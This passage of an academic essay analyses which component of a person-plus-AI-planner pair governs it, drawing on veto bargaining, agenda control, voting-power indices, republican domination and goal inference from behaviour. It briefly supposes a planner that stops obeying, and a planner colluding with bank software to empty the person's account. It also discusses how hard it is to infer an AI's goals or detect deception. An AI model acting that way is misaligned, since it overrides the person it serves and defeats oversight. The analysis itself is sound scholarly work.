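Kim and colleagues prove that a more elaborate test would not serve the planner better. They also find that the benefit is greatest when the two sides expect to disagree a lot. If the ideal ranges from −0.4 to 1, its average is 0.3 and silence gets the planner an accepted rate of 0.6. The best test raises that rate to 0.67 but carries a 5 percent risk of rejection, and it reduces the planner's loss only from 0.160 to 0.153. If the range starts at −1/3 or higher, silence is best.

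These results depend on strong assumptions. If the planner already knew the person's ideal and announced it, the person would have no reason to believe the announcement, because the planner wants a high rate whatever the truth is. If the vetoer's loss is proportional to the distance instead of its square, the average no longer determines what the vetoer will accept, and revealing something can help the proposer even when the ideal is certainly above the default. A veto in this model also doesn't necessarily result from poor information, since the proposer may plan for an occasional veto to get a higher rate.

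A component with the right to choose any option can still lose influence if it doesn't know enough about the options. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior can always overrule a subordinate, but a superior who has not studied the options accepts the subordinate's proposal for fear of picking something worse. If she has time to study one decision in five, and the subordinate knows the options nine times in ten, the subordinate's choice prevails in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 percent of cases. She loses more control if she has too many decisions to make or must make them quickly. But if she checks everything, subordinates put less effort into finding good options because they expect her to overrule them. In the savings pair, the person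 could get 0.3 by taking over the right to propose, but only if they knew enough to work out that 0.3 was the right figure.

### Agendas for a group of voters

When a group decides by majority, no single member can block a proposal, and this can make the proposer far more powerful. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reported that in some circumstances it seems possible to control a group's decision by controlling only its agenda. This is because a majority's preferences can be circular even when no member's are. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, give an example with four policies, three voters and an agenda setter who makes all the proposals but doesn't vote.

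| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda setter | w | x | y | z |
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

Two of the three voters prefer w to x, two prefer x to y, and two prefer y to z, but all three prefer z to w. The first default is z, the policy the setter likes least. In each round, the setter proposes a policy, and voters choose between it and the current default. The winner becomes the new default, and the final default takes effect.

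McKelvey showed in 1976 how much a setter can influence the outcome if voters consider only the current vote. Here the setter proposes y, then x, then w. Each proposal beats the one before, so the group ends up with w.

In 1984 Shepsle and Weingast proved that if voters look ahead and the setter has to announce the whole list of proposals in advance, the setter cannot reach any policy that the default covers. A policy p covers a policy q if a majority prefers p to q and every policy that beats p also beats q. In the example z covers w, because a majority prefers z to w, and y, the only policy that beats z, also beats w. The setter does best by announcing x for the first round and y for the second. Voters know that if they reject x, y will go on to beat z, so they are choosing between x and y, and a majority prefers x. Foresight therefore seemed to protect voters, at least partly.

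Ali and colleagues allow the setter to choose each proposal after seeing how the earlier votes went. The setter can no longer commit to a plan, which might have been a weakness, and the voters still look ahead. With three rounds, one can find the result by working backwards:

- In round three, the setter proposes its favourite among the policies that beat the current default. A default of z therefore ends as y, y ends as x, and x ends as w.
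- In round two, if the default is still z, the setter proposes y. Passing it leads to x and rejecting it leads to y. Voters 1 and 2 prefer x, so it passes. If the default is already y, the setter proposes x, and by the same reasoning the group ends up with w.
- In round one, the setter again proposes y. Passing it leads to w, and rejecting it leaves z with two rounds to go, which leads to x. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so it passes.

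The setter gets its first choice, and every voter ends up with something worse than the initial default, z, even though they all foresee this outcome. If voters 1 and 3 could bind themselves to reject every proposal, they would keep z. But in the last round voter 3 would choose between z and y, and y is voter 3's favourite. Since everyone expects voter 3 to accept y, the agreement collapses.

The result depends on a condition that Ali and colleagues call manipulability. A problem is manipulable if, for every policy except the setter's favourite, there is another that both the setter and a majority of voters strictly prefer. Suppose there are finitely many policies and nobody is indifferent between any two. Then, given enough rounds, the setter is sure to get its favourite from every starting point if and only if the problem is manipulable. The number of rounds needed is at most the number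 of policies minus one, which is three here.

Manipulability normally fails when the policies lie along a single line, as savings rates do. If three people with ideals of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 vote on the planner's proposals, with a default of 0, the planner can get at most 0.6. Any higher rate would lose the votes of the first two, and further rounds won't help. When policies differ in at least three respects and people prefer whatever is closest to their ideal, manipulability almost always holds. A planner that could combine the savings rate with decisions about insurance and housing would therefore have much more power over the group. Letting the planner move money from one voter to another has the same effect.

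The setter also benefits from a deadline. If the rounds in the four-policy example could continue for as long as the setter kept winning votes, the group would stop at y. Voters would refuse to replace y with x, because they would expect the setter to replace x with w afterwards, and a majority prefers y to w. If the last round is known, voters can trust the setter not to change its final offer.

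The setter still cannot dictate to someone who has a true veto. Suppose that in the three-round example a proposal needs a majority that includes voter 1. Voter 1's favourite is the default, z, so nothing passes and the setter is left with its last choice. If voter 2 holds the veto instead, the group ends up with x, and if voter 3 holds it, with y. In each case the vetoer gets their own favourite, though the savings pair shows that this does not always happen. A vetoer can always keep the original default by rejecting every proposal. All three voters prefer z to w, so giving any one of them a veto is enough to rule out w.

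Ali and colleagues allow for this exception in their results for other voting rules. When the group is dividing something like money, the setter can get everything it wants under any rule that gives no voter a veto. In each round, it can take a share from one voter and use part of it to win the support of the others. With nine voters, nine rounds are enough if eight votes are required. If all nine are required, every voter has a veto and the result no longer applies.

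## Whose goals prevail when the components disagree

In the four-policy example, the agenda setter got its favourite policy, which was no voter's first choice. By the third test, a component governs if its goals prevail when the components conflict, so there is a good case that the setter governs that group. But a component can win a single conflict by coincidence. To rule that out, we have to ask what would have happened if one of the components had wanted something else.

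To find out whether the person influences the savings pair, we change only the person's goals and see whether the outcome changes. To find out whether the person's goals prevail, we change only the planner's goals and see whether the person still gets what they want.

The answers can differ. In one case, the planner proposes a rate, the person can veto it, and the default is zero. The agreed rate moves with the person's ideal, so the person has influence. But if the person's ideal stays at 30 while the planner's rises from 10 to 60, the agreed rate equals the planner's ideal throughout, and the person gets 30 only when the planner's ideal is also 30.

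### Dahl's definition of power

The political scientist Robert Dahl defined power by a similar comparison in *The Concept of Power* (1957). A has power over B to the extent that A can make B do things B would not otherwise do. A policeman has power over drivers when he makes them turn off a road where most traffic goes straight ahead. Someone who stands on a street corner and commands drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, even though they all comply, because they would have kept to the right anyway.

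Dahl measures the amount of power as a difference between two probabilities,

M = p₁ − p₂,

where p₁ is the probability that B does something if A acts, and p₂ is the probability that B does it if A does not act. In his example, there is a 1 percent chance that a student called Jones will read a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 percent, so M is 0.98. If Dahl only asks politely and the chance stays at 1 percent, M is zero. M can also be negative. A father who asks his son to stay at home and mow the lawn, and thereby drives him out to go swimming, has a large effect on his son's Saturday, but the lawn stays long. A component therefore needs more than an effect on the composite to govern it. The effect also has to serve the component's goals.

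Dahl adds that A's action must come before B's response. He imagines a company whose president announces policies that the top officials immediately carry out. An investigation then finds that every policy came from the head of sales. Checking who acted first helps in a case like this, but it can mislead when one component anticipates another, as when a planner stays below a limit that the person has never had to enforce.

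### Success, influence and luck

Suppose the person and the planner face 100 yes-or-no decisions. They agree on 95, and the planner wins the other 5. The person gets their way 95 percent of the time, but has no influence if the planner would have made the same choices whatever the person wanted.

A record of who wanted what would not show this. Suppose the planner favoured "yes" 50 times and "no" 50 times, and the person agreed with 48 of the yes choices and 47 of the no choices. The pair then chose yes in 48 of the 51 cases where the person wanted yes (94 percent), and in 2 of the 49 cases where the person wanted no (4 percent). From those figures, Dahl's formula would give the person a power of 0.90, when the true figure is zero.

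Dahl met this problem when he and two colleagues ranked 34 American senators by influence, using votes from 1946 to 1954. They compared how often the Senate passed measures a senator voted for with how often it passed measures he voted against. A senator who had no position of his own, but always guessed which side would win and joined it, would rank highest. Dahl calls such a senator a chameleon. To identify one, he needed to know what senators did before each vote, and there were hardly any records of that.

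The person in the savings pair might have learned to want whatever the planner recommends. The planner might be working out what the person wants and doing it, in which case the person has a great deal of influence. Or the two might just have similar tastes. All three cases would produce the same record of 95 agreements. They differ in whether the planner would have chosen differently if the person had changed their mind.

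*Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) discusses Brian Barry's distinction between luck and decisiveness. Barry defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the increase in that probability if you try. Someone who has a 0.95 chance of getting what they want whether or not they try has a luck of 0.95 and a decisiveness of zero. For Barry, an actor's power depends on how much opposition it could overcome. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful.

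Keith Dowding defines an actor's power as the probability that the actor gets what they want, if they try, across all possible worlds that differ from ours only in what everyone else prefers. If the planner wanted the opposite of what the person wanted in half of those worlds, and always won, the person's success rate would drop from 95 percent to 50 percent.

Dowding also thought that luck could be systematic. In his example, governments that have to win the next election would risk defeat by moving to a socialist economy, so capitalists get what they want without intervening. He would test whether they are powerful as well as lucky by asking whether they could respond if someone challenged their interests. Lukes and Haglund object that "systematic luck" does not explain anything. Politicians look after business partly because investors' ordinary decisions affect their chances of re-election,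 and Lukes and Haglund see that as power even if no investor intends it.

Their objection has some merit for the savings pair too. If the person tried ten planners and kept the one whose advice they liked best, that choice helps explain why they agree with it 95 percent of the time. A test of only this year's 100 decisions would miss the person's influence in choosing the planner. But that influence won't help if the planner's goals later change, unless the person can still replace it.

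### Counting decisive votes

When components vote, we can count how often each is decisive. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022) defines a decisive voter as one who could have changed the result by voting differently while everyone else voted the same way. The Banzhaf index compares voters by this count. It is named after John Banzhaf, who applied it to American presidential elections in *One Man, 3.312 Votes* (1968), although Lionel Penrose had used the same measure in 1946.

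Suppose a company has three shareholders, A, B and C, with 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 51 votes to pass. Three combinations are large enough:

| In favour | Votes | Who could defeat the proposal by switching |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99 | A or B |
| A and C | 51 | A or C |
| A, B and C | 100 | only A |

B and C together have 50 votes, one short of the 51 needed. A is therefore decisive three times and B and C once each, so A has 60 percent of the power and B and C have 20 percent each. B's 49 votes carry no more power than C's single vote. *Calculating Power* gives a similar example from the Scottish Parliament, where the Liberal Democrats have 14 more seats than the Greens but both parties have a Banzhaf index of 11.1 percent.

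One can also express the result as a probability. If everyone votes independently and is equally likely to vote either way, A's probability of being decisive is 3/4, because A is decisive in three of the four ways the other two shareholders can vote. B and C each have a probability of 1/4. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) connects this probability to a more general measure, the number of outcomes a member can bring about when the other members' preferences are fixed. In a yes-or-no vote, that number is two for a decisive member and one for anyone else, so a member's average is one plus the probability of being decisive.

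Under the same assumption, members always get their way when they are decisive and get it half the time when they are not. A therefore succeeds 87.5 percent of the time, B and C 62.5 percent, and someone with no votes 50 percent. *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems* (2017) stresses that such a close connection between success and decisiveness holds only under this way of assigning probabilities. It fails for the person who succeeds 95 percent of the time and is never decisive.

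The index therefore describes what the rules allow, which *Voting in the European Union* calls potential rather than actual voting power. If A and B always vote against each other, each is still as likely to vote yes as no, and C votes independently, then C, the smallest shareholder, is decisive half the time, while B, with 49 times as many votes, is decisive only a quarter of the time.

### Subjects, stakes and joint decisions

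One component may win on some subjects and lose on others. In Dahl's ranking, Senator Byrd was among the most influential senators on tax and economic policy but among the least influential on foreign policy. The winner can also change from minute to minute, as when one hand of a neurological patient undoes the buttons the other has just fastened. It may therefore be impossible to name one component that prevails overall.

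Conflicts also differ in importance. Suppose the person wins 95 small conflicts, each worth one point to the person, and the planner wins 5 large ones, each worth 100. The person has won 95 percent of the conflicts but only 95 of the 595 points, or about 16 percent. A planner that wanted to keep the person content might concede the small conflicts because it could do so and still win most of the points.

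Giving each conflict a weight helps only if we know whose weights to use. The person may care most about keeping their house and the planner about the savings rate, so each could prevail more by its own weights. Lukes and Haglund argue that we can't judge how significant an outcome is without value judgements about people's interests. Dahl likewise found no single scale for power. He could get ten students to come to an examination on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. He thought it would be arbitrary to say who had more power, unless there was some reason to treat the two cases as comparable.

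Other decisions are overdetermined, meaning that more than one component did enough to bring about the outcome. Suppose the person and the planner can each block the purchase of a boat, and both do. If either had agreed to it, the other would still have blocked it. Changing one component's goals at a time makes no difference, so by the conflict test neither had any influence, even though together they stopped the purchase. Changing both components' goals at once can confirm that the outcome depends on the pair, but not how to divide the credit between them.

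The test also fails to detect influence when one component has already changed what the other wants, because no conflict is left to observe.

### Getting one's way by permission

Suppose the planner always obeys the person. The person gets their way on all 100 decisions, and the planner would have done the opposite if they had wanted it to. The person has as much influence as anyone could have, but the planner could stop obeying at any time.

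According to republican political theory, the person is not in control. One of the theory's standard examples is a slave who is still unfree even though his kindly master never interferes. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, hold that people are free in a choice only to the extent that nobody else has an uncontrolled ability to interfere in it. Their protection against interference must continue to work if they come to want something different and, more importantly, if the other party does. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, gives the example of an employer who could fire an employee for speaking out about politics but allows it at election time. The employee can speak only because the employer permits it, so the employer's will is "ultimately in charge".

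We can apply this requirement to the savings pair by changing the planner's goals, including its willingness to obey, and seeing whether the person still gets their way. If a planner that stopped obeying could simply invest the whole income, the person gets their way only because the planner permits it. But the person can keep the savings rate down whatever the planner wants if the bank releases no more than the person has approved. The protection does not have to be perfect. Lovett and Pettit suggest it is enough if people can look each other in the eye without reason to fear the other's power to interfere or to defer to it.

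Even so, a pair whose planner obeys the person by choice is currently pursuing the person's goals. It would be strange to say it is pursuing the planner's goals, unless the planner wants only to obey. The robustness requirement therefore seems to be a better test of whether a component's control is secure than of whose goals the composite is currently pursuing.

*Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) argues that advertising and social media algorithms already dominate people. It also reports an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms cannot be dominating agents because they have no will, though they may transmit the will of their creators. This argument is weaker for a component that has goals. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of those circumstances, and a capable planner would meet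 that standard.

A more serious objection is that nobody could satisfy the requirement. Thomas Simpson argued in 2017 that we are always surrounded by people who could overpower us if they joined forces. Only self-restraint stops the customers in a café from throwing out anyone who walks in. Republicans do not count self-restraint as protection, so it seems they must say that the customers dominate everyone who comes in. Niko Kolodny makes a similar objection. In the savings pair, the bank protects the person from the planner, but the bank and the planner could empty the account together. If no component can meet the requirement, we can't use it to tell which ones are in control.

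Lovett and Pettit reply that people who could form a team do not yet have the team's abilities. Suppose two residents near a park each secretly want to attack a jogger, and neither could manage it alone. They can't do it together until each knows what the other wants and they share a plan, and asking around is risky. By contrast, suppose a black customer entered a café full of white people in the American South in the early twentieth century. If the others all knew that they would support whoever told the customer to leave, they already had the ability to act together, even if nobody said a word. Pettit describes this as the difference between an agent's ability to interfere and the possibility that such an agent will come to exist.

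Kolodny answers that ignorance of one another's wishes is hardly an external constraint, and that the wishes are likely to come to light. Pettit accepts that they may, but says this means only that domination is likely later, not that it exists now. He and Lovett take the same view of a case with three masters, any two of whom could control a slave together but have not yet arranged to. The slave has good reason to fear that they will, but on this view they do not yet dominate the slave.

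The reply works well for strangers who would have to find each other and take a risk, but less well for components that communicate constantly. If the bank's software and the planner exchange messages all day, they could agree on a plan almost instantly, and the person would gain little from knowing that they had not done so yet.

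## Whose preferences best explain what the composite does

To check whose goals prevail, we have to know each component's goals, which we usually can't observe directly and have to infer from behaviour. The fourth test applies the same kind of inference to the composite. Under this test, a component governs if its preferences explain and predict the composite's choices better than any other component's do. The test's value therefore depends on how much we can learn about goals from behaviour.

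### The intentional stance

The test draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. Someone who takes the physical stance toward a chess computer calculates the currents in its circuits. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that it will run its program as the programmer intended. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent that knows the rules and wants to win, and so expects it to capture an undefended queen. For Dennett, a system only has to be reliably predictable from the intentional stance to have beliefs and goals.

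Attributing a goal to something has to let us predict more than we could without it, or predict the same things with less effort. Otherwise, we might attribute goals to too many things. Dennett joked that a lectern stays where it is because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. The prediction is correct, but we could make it just as easily by knowing that heavy furniture stays put.

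Critics also complained that Dennett had turned goals into useful fictions. He replied in a 1991 paper, "Real Patterns", that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item, whether or not anyone has found that description. Suppose a printer produces 900 dots in black and white bars but gets a tenth of them wrong. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, while listing only the exceptions takes about 420, plus a few more to describe the bars. That saving doesn't depend on who is looking at the picture. If the printer got half the dots wrong at random, there would be no saving and no pattern.

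On this view, goals are patterns in behaviour. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he ordered some shares. They would still miss something real if they did not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order.

Daniel Dennett accepted that two people might find different patterns in the same noisy data, each with its own exceptions, and predict equally well. He thought that no deeper fact would then settle which beliefs and goals the system really has. If the two patterns correspond to the goals of different components, there is also no deeper fact about which component's goals govern the composite.

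### Systems that adapt to the effects of their actions

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider.

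In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten, but the floor is icy, so one time in four the mouse slips the opposite way. By going right it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and by going left with probability 0.3. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, a mouse that has had time to learn this will go left. If the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually slips, it should also set off to the left. A clockwork mouse that always ran right would not change direction in either case.

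Further experiments can separate ends from means. The experimenter stops a variable from affecting anything else, then checks whether the system still responds to changes in how that variable comes about. Suppose the savings planner's maker earns a fee on whatever the pair saves. If the planner stops pushing for a high savings rate once the fee no longer depends on savings, then the fee was its goal and the savings were only a means.

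Under this definition, an existing thermostat is not an agent, because it would go on using the heater as before if the heater began to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues draw the same conclusion about most trained AI systems whose behaviour no longer changes. If the planner would keep making the same proposals in a changed market but its maker would retrain it, the adaptive agent includes the maker, which is not a component of the savings pair.

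### Scoring a goal by its predictions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace this yes-or-no answer with a score. They ask how much better we can predict a decision by assuming that the system is optimising a given utility function than by guessing at random. So as not to count only perfect agents, they allow for any level of competence. For a single decision, the model gives each option a probability proportional to e<sup>βU</sup>, where U is the option's expected utility. When β is zero the choice is random, and as β grows the better option becomes more certain. With n options, the score is

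average of [ln(probability the model gave to the actual choice) − ln(1/n)],

using whichever β predicts best.

In the paper's example, a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and it heads toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it a utility of −1. The best β is ln 2, which gives moving toward the cheese a probability of 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability assigned to the mouse's choice is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln ½ = −0.69 for a random guess, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score zero. These scores measure the saving Dennett had in mind, since 0.69 in natural logarithms is one bit, the amount of information needed to record a choice between left and right.

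The score stays the same if we multiply all the utilities by a constant or add a constant to them. It also stays the same if we reverse them, so a mouse that reliably avoids the cheese scores as high as one that reliably finds it. This is a problem for the savings pair. Suppose the pair repeatedly chooses between 40 and 60 percent, and picks 60 in 80 percent of cases. The planner prefers 60 and the person prefers 40, yet both sets of preferences score 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the score could be made negative when the system does worse than chance by the utility function in question. The planner's preferences would then score 0.19 and the person's −0.19.

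### One record and three stories

With only two options and known preferences, the fourth test works well. It runs into trouble when an observer has to work out the preferences from the choices. Suppose the law caps the savings rate at a different level each year, and an outsider sees only the caps and the rates:

| Year | Highest rate allowed | Rate chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 |
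| 3 | 80 | 60 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 |

Three stories fit this record perfectly.

- **Obedience.** The person's ideal is 60, and the planner gets as close to it as the law allows.
- **Veto.** The person's ideal is 30 and the planner's is 100. The planner proposes the highest rate that the person will accept over a default of zero, which is 60 or the cap.
- **Compromise.** The ideals are again 30 and 100, but the pair minimises a weighted sum of the two losses, 4(s − 30)² + 3(s − 100)², where s is the savings rate. The minimum is at 60, which is nobody's ideal.

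In the obedience story, the pair pursues the person's goals well. In the veto story, it pursues the planner's goals under a constraint, and in the compromise story, it pursues a goal that neither component holds. Another ten years of caps would not help us tell the stories apart, because the result in all three is always 60 or the cap, whichever is lower.

Some other changes would separate them:

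| Change | Obedience | Veto | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| The default rises from 0 to 20 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| The person's ideal falls by 10 | 50 | 40 | 54 |
| The planner's ideal falls by 10 | 60 | 60 | 56 |

An observer who can change the default can identify the veto story. The other two are much harder to tell apart, because

4(s − 30)² + 3(s − 100)² = 7(s − 60)² + 8,400.

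The compromise loss is 7 times the obedient pair's loss plus a constant. The two pairs would therefore make the same choice from any set of savings rates, or of gambles over savings rates, and MacDermott and colleagues' measure would give them identical scores. We can use the measure to tell that the pair steers toward 60, but not whether the person wanted 60. To learn that, we need separate evidence about the person, such as how they save without the planner. We can't get that kind of evidence for components that never act alone.

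### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

The three stories all assume that the pair is good at getting what it is after. Without that assumption there are many more. Perhaps the person's ideal is 30 and the pair is pursuing it badly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how far this problem extends. Their argument has five steps:

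1. Behaviour results from what an agent wants together with a decision procedure that turns wants into actions.
2. An observer can learn, at most, how the agent would behave in every situation.
3. For any behaviour and any wants, some decision procedure leads from those wants to that behaviour. One that ignores the wants and always produces the behaviour will do.
4. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any wants.
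5. Preferring simpler explanations does not solve the problem, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be.

The fifth step is surprising because scientists normally reject absurd explanations as needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the wants and the procedure. Anyone who has both can reconstruct the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. But several absurd explanations are barely longer than that description, including one in which the agent wants nothing and behaves that way regardless, and another in which it wants, at every moment, only to do exactly what it does.

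A sensible explanation also has to describe people's biases. In one experiment, seeing the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for various goods. To separate these people's wants from their mistakes, an explanation would have to specify how strong this bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones. They do prove that reversing any explanation adds almost no complexity. For example, someone who wants savings and chooses well behaves just like someone who hates savings and always makes the worst possible choice.

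The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, one in which operations such as "reverse this" are short. Somebody could design a language that gave the sensible explanation a one-character name, but they would need to know that explanation first. A 2022 paper, *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, restates the result: the wants and the procedure together contain strictly more information than the behaviour does.

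Assuming that the agent is perfectly rational would not be enough to identify its goal either. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that every deterministic behaviour is the uniquely best one for some combination of goal and environment, and generally for many. Several goals can therefore fit the same behaviour if the observer does not know what environment the agent takes itself to be in.

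People constantly judge one another's goals, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions do not come from observation. Dennett makes such an assumption when he tells us to treat the system as rational, and it rules out the saver who hates saving. So the argument is a weaker objection to the intentional stance than to the hope of inferring goals from behaviour without any assumptions.

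But these assumptions are much weaker for composite agents than for people. We have a fair idea of how forgetful or impatient a person is likely to be, but little idea of how badly a person and a planner are likely to pursue a joint goal. AI components make this harder. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that with animals we can usually take drives such as feeding and fleeing for granted and infer beliefs from actions. With language models, we are often unsure of both the beliefs and the goals.

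### Frames, boundaries and levels of description

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that even the question of whether something is an agent has no answer until we make certain choices. They start from a definition on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They then argue that each of these depends on a choice that the system does not settle for us:

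- We can draw the boundary of a person using a stick so as to include the stick or leave it out.
- Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causes we include in our model.
- A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, unless we adopt some principle that rules out trivial goals.
- A fixed rule that turns inputs into outputs is adaptive if any change of output counts as adapting, and not adaptive if only a change of rule counts.

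They conclude that because these choices are arbitrary, agency is relative to a "reference frame" made up of all four. In the savings pair, we could treat the planner as the person's stick, which makes the person the only agent. Or we could draw a boundary around each of them and find two agents bargaining.

Most of the argument is convincing, but "arbitrary" is too strong. A passenger's speed also depends on the frame, yet anyone who wants to know when the train will arrive has good reason to measure it from the ground. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, and mention predictive power as one possible principle. If we chose a frame in which the planner is a mere tool, we would predict that the savings rate does not depend on what the planner wants, which may be false.

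Two descriptions of a system can also both be right. Kenton and colleagues discuss the actor-critic, a common design for AI systems that learn by trial and error. The critic's goal is to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor's goal is to choose the action with the highest prediction. Neither has the goal of getting reward, but together they behave like a single agent that does. Kenton and colleagues diagram the system both as two agents and as one, and regard both diagrams as accurate.

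Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) explain why in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. A coarse model correctly summarizes a detailed one if we can translate changes to the detailed model into changes to the coarse one that lead to the same outcomes. They prove that the one-agent model of the actor-critic meets this standard. The goal that best predicts the whole system belongs to neither the actor nor the critic, so by the fourth test neither component governs it.

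The researchers also tried the idea on a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in all, who voted on how much their country should pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tested whether they could predict the results by treating each country as a single agent. Compared with predicting no change, this cut the error by 89 percent when the median vote decided, and by 95 percent under a more elaborate system, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, it did 9 percent worse than predicting no change. In that case one citizen's preferences fully explain each decision, but no stable set of preferences explains the country's decisions over time. Some component can therefore govern each choice a composite makes even though no one component governs the composite overall.

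### How finely to describe a goal

Choosing a frame still leaves open how precisely to describe the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, and whether it wants to eat it now or only to secure it for later. We can always make a description of a goal more detailed by adding a condition, and if that condition has held in every case so far, both descriptions fit the behaviour equally well. They argue that measurement therefore cannot single out one goal unless somebody has already defined the goals precisely, which is impractical outside toy examples.

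An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues illustrates the problem. They rewarded an agent for reaching any of up to four goal squares on a grid. With one goal square, its best strategy scored 37.8 for the true reward. With four, the score fell to 18.9, because success at an easier goal is weaker evidence of trying. But a search over other possible goals found one that scored about 35. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal that included only those squares predicted its behaviour better than its actual reward did. Likewise, a planner that always picks the same fund for someone's retirement may seem to have the goal of promoting that fund.

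Rajcic and Søgaard's other main argument concerns agents that influence each other. Two mice smell the same cheese, and each considers the other when deciding where to go. If one sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The answer depends on what the other mouse thinks the first will do, and so on without end. MacDermott and colleagues' measure assumes a single agent in an environment that does not reason about that agent. To extend the measure, a researcher has to assume a theory of how agents reason about each other, for instance that they cooperate or compete, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

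This matters for composites because their components are always in the mice's position. A person who accepts 60 percent may like that figure, or may expect that refusing would lead to something worse. Rajcic and Søgaard's argument shows that a goal inferred from one component's behaviour depends on assumptions about how that component expects the others to behave. But as they acknowledge, a calculation can be difficult and still have an answer. Small cases are often manageable, and we could work out the veto story exactly.

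### Looking inside

One response is to stop relying on behaviour. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that inferring agency only from behaviour makes behaviour the definition of agency, even though a system's behaviour can mislead us about its internal workings. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) similarly distinguishes predicting a system's behaviour with the intentional stance from finding what causes that behaviour.

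Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which looking inside an agent helps identify its preferences. Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his manner that he holds the unlikely pair. She calls in both cases. But if Alice were a computer program, we could check whether the program estimates its chances from the cards and calls when they are good, or estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls when they are poor.

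An engineer could examine the savings planner's code in the same way. Code that doubles the person's ideal, subtracts the default and proposes the result would support the veto story, while code that weighs two losses against each other would support the compromise story. This works only if the parts of the program represent what they seem to. A variable called "person's ideal" might hold the average ideal of last year's customers, and the variables in a brain or a neural network have no labels.

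Rajcic and Søgaard add that different mechanisms can implement the same goal, and that part of a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, without any internal representation of cheese. They also trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that a network's internals don't reveal its goal, because the test used only raw weights and, as they concede, the classifiers may be at fault.

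### Intervening

Another response is to intervene and observe the result, as Kenton and colleagues do. Intervening exposes the rock in the pipe, and changing the default exposes the veto story in the savings pair. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that intervening may also separate a system's true goals from goals that only happen to fit its usual circumstances, which their own measure cannot do.

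It does not answer Armstrong and Mindermann, however. Their observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, including any an experimenter could create, and still cannot tell what it wants. Changing the circumstances also cannot separate the obedience explanation from the compromise explanation. That requires changing what a component wants, as when testing whose goals prevail. If an agent's wants change and its behaviour does not, its procedure must ignore those wants, so this kind of intervention can also rule out some of the absurd explanations. But the experimenter has to know that the wants changed, and by how much, which requires some way of identifying wants other than the behaviour in dispute.

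### Living with several answers

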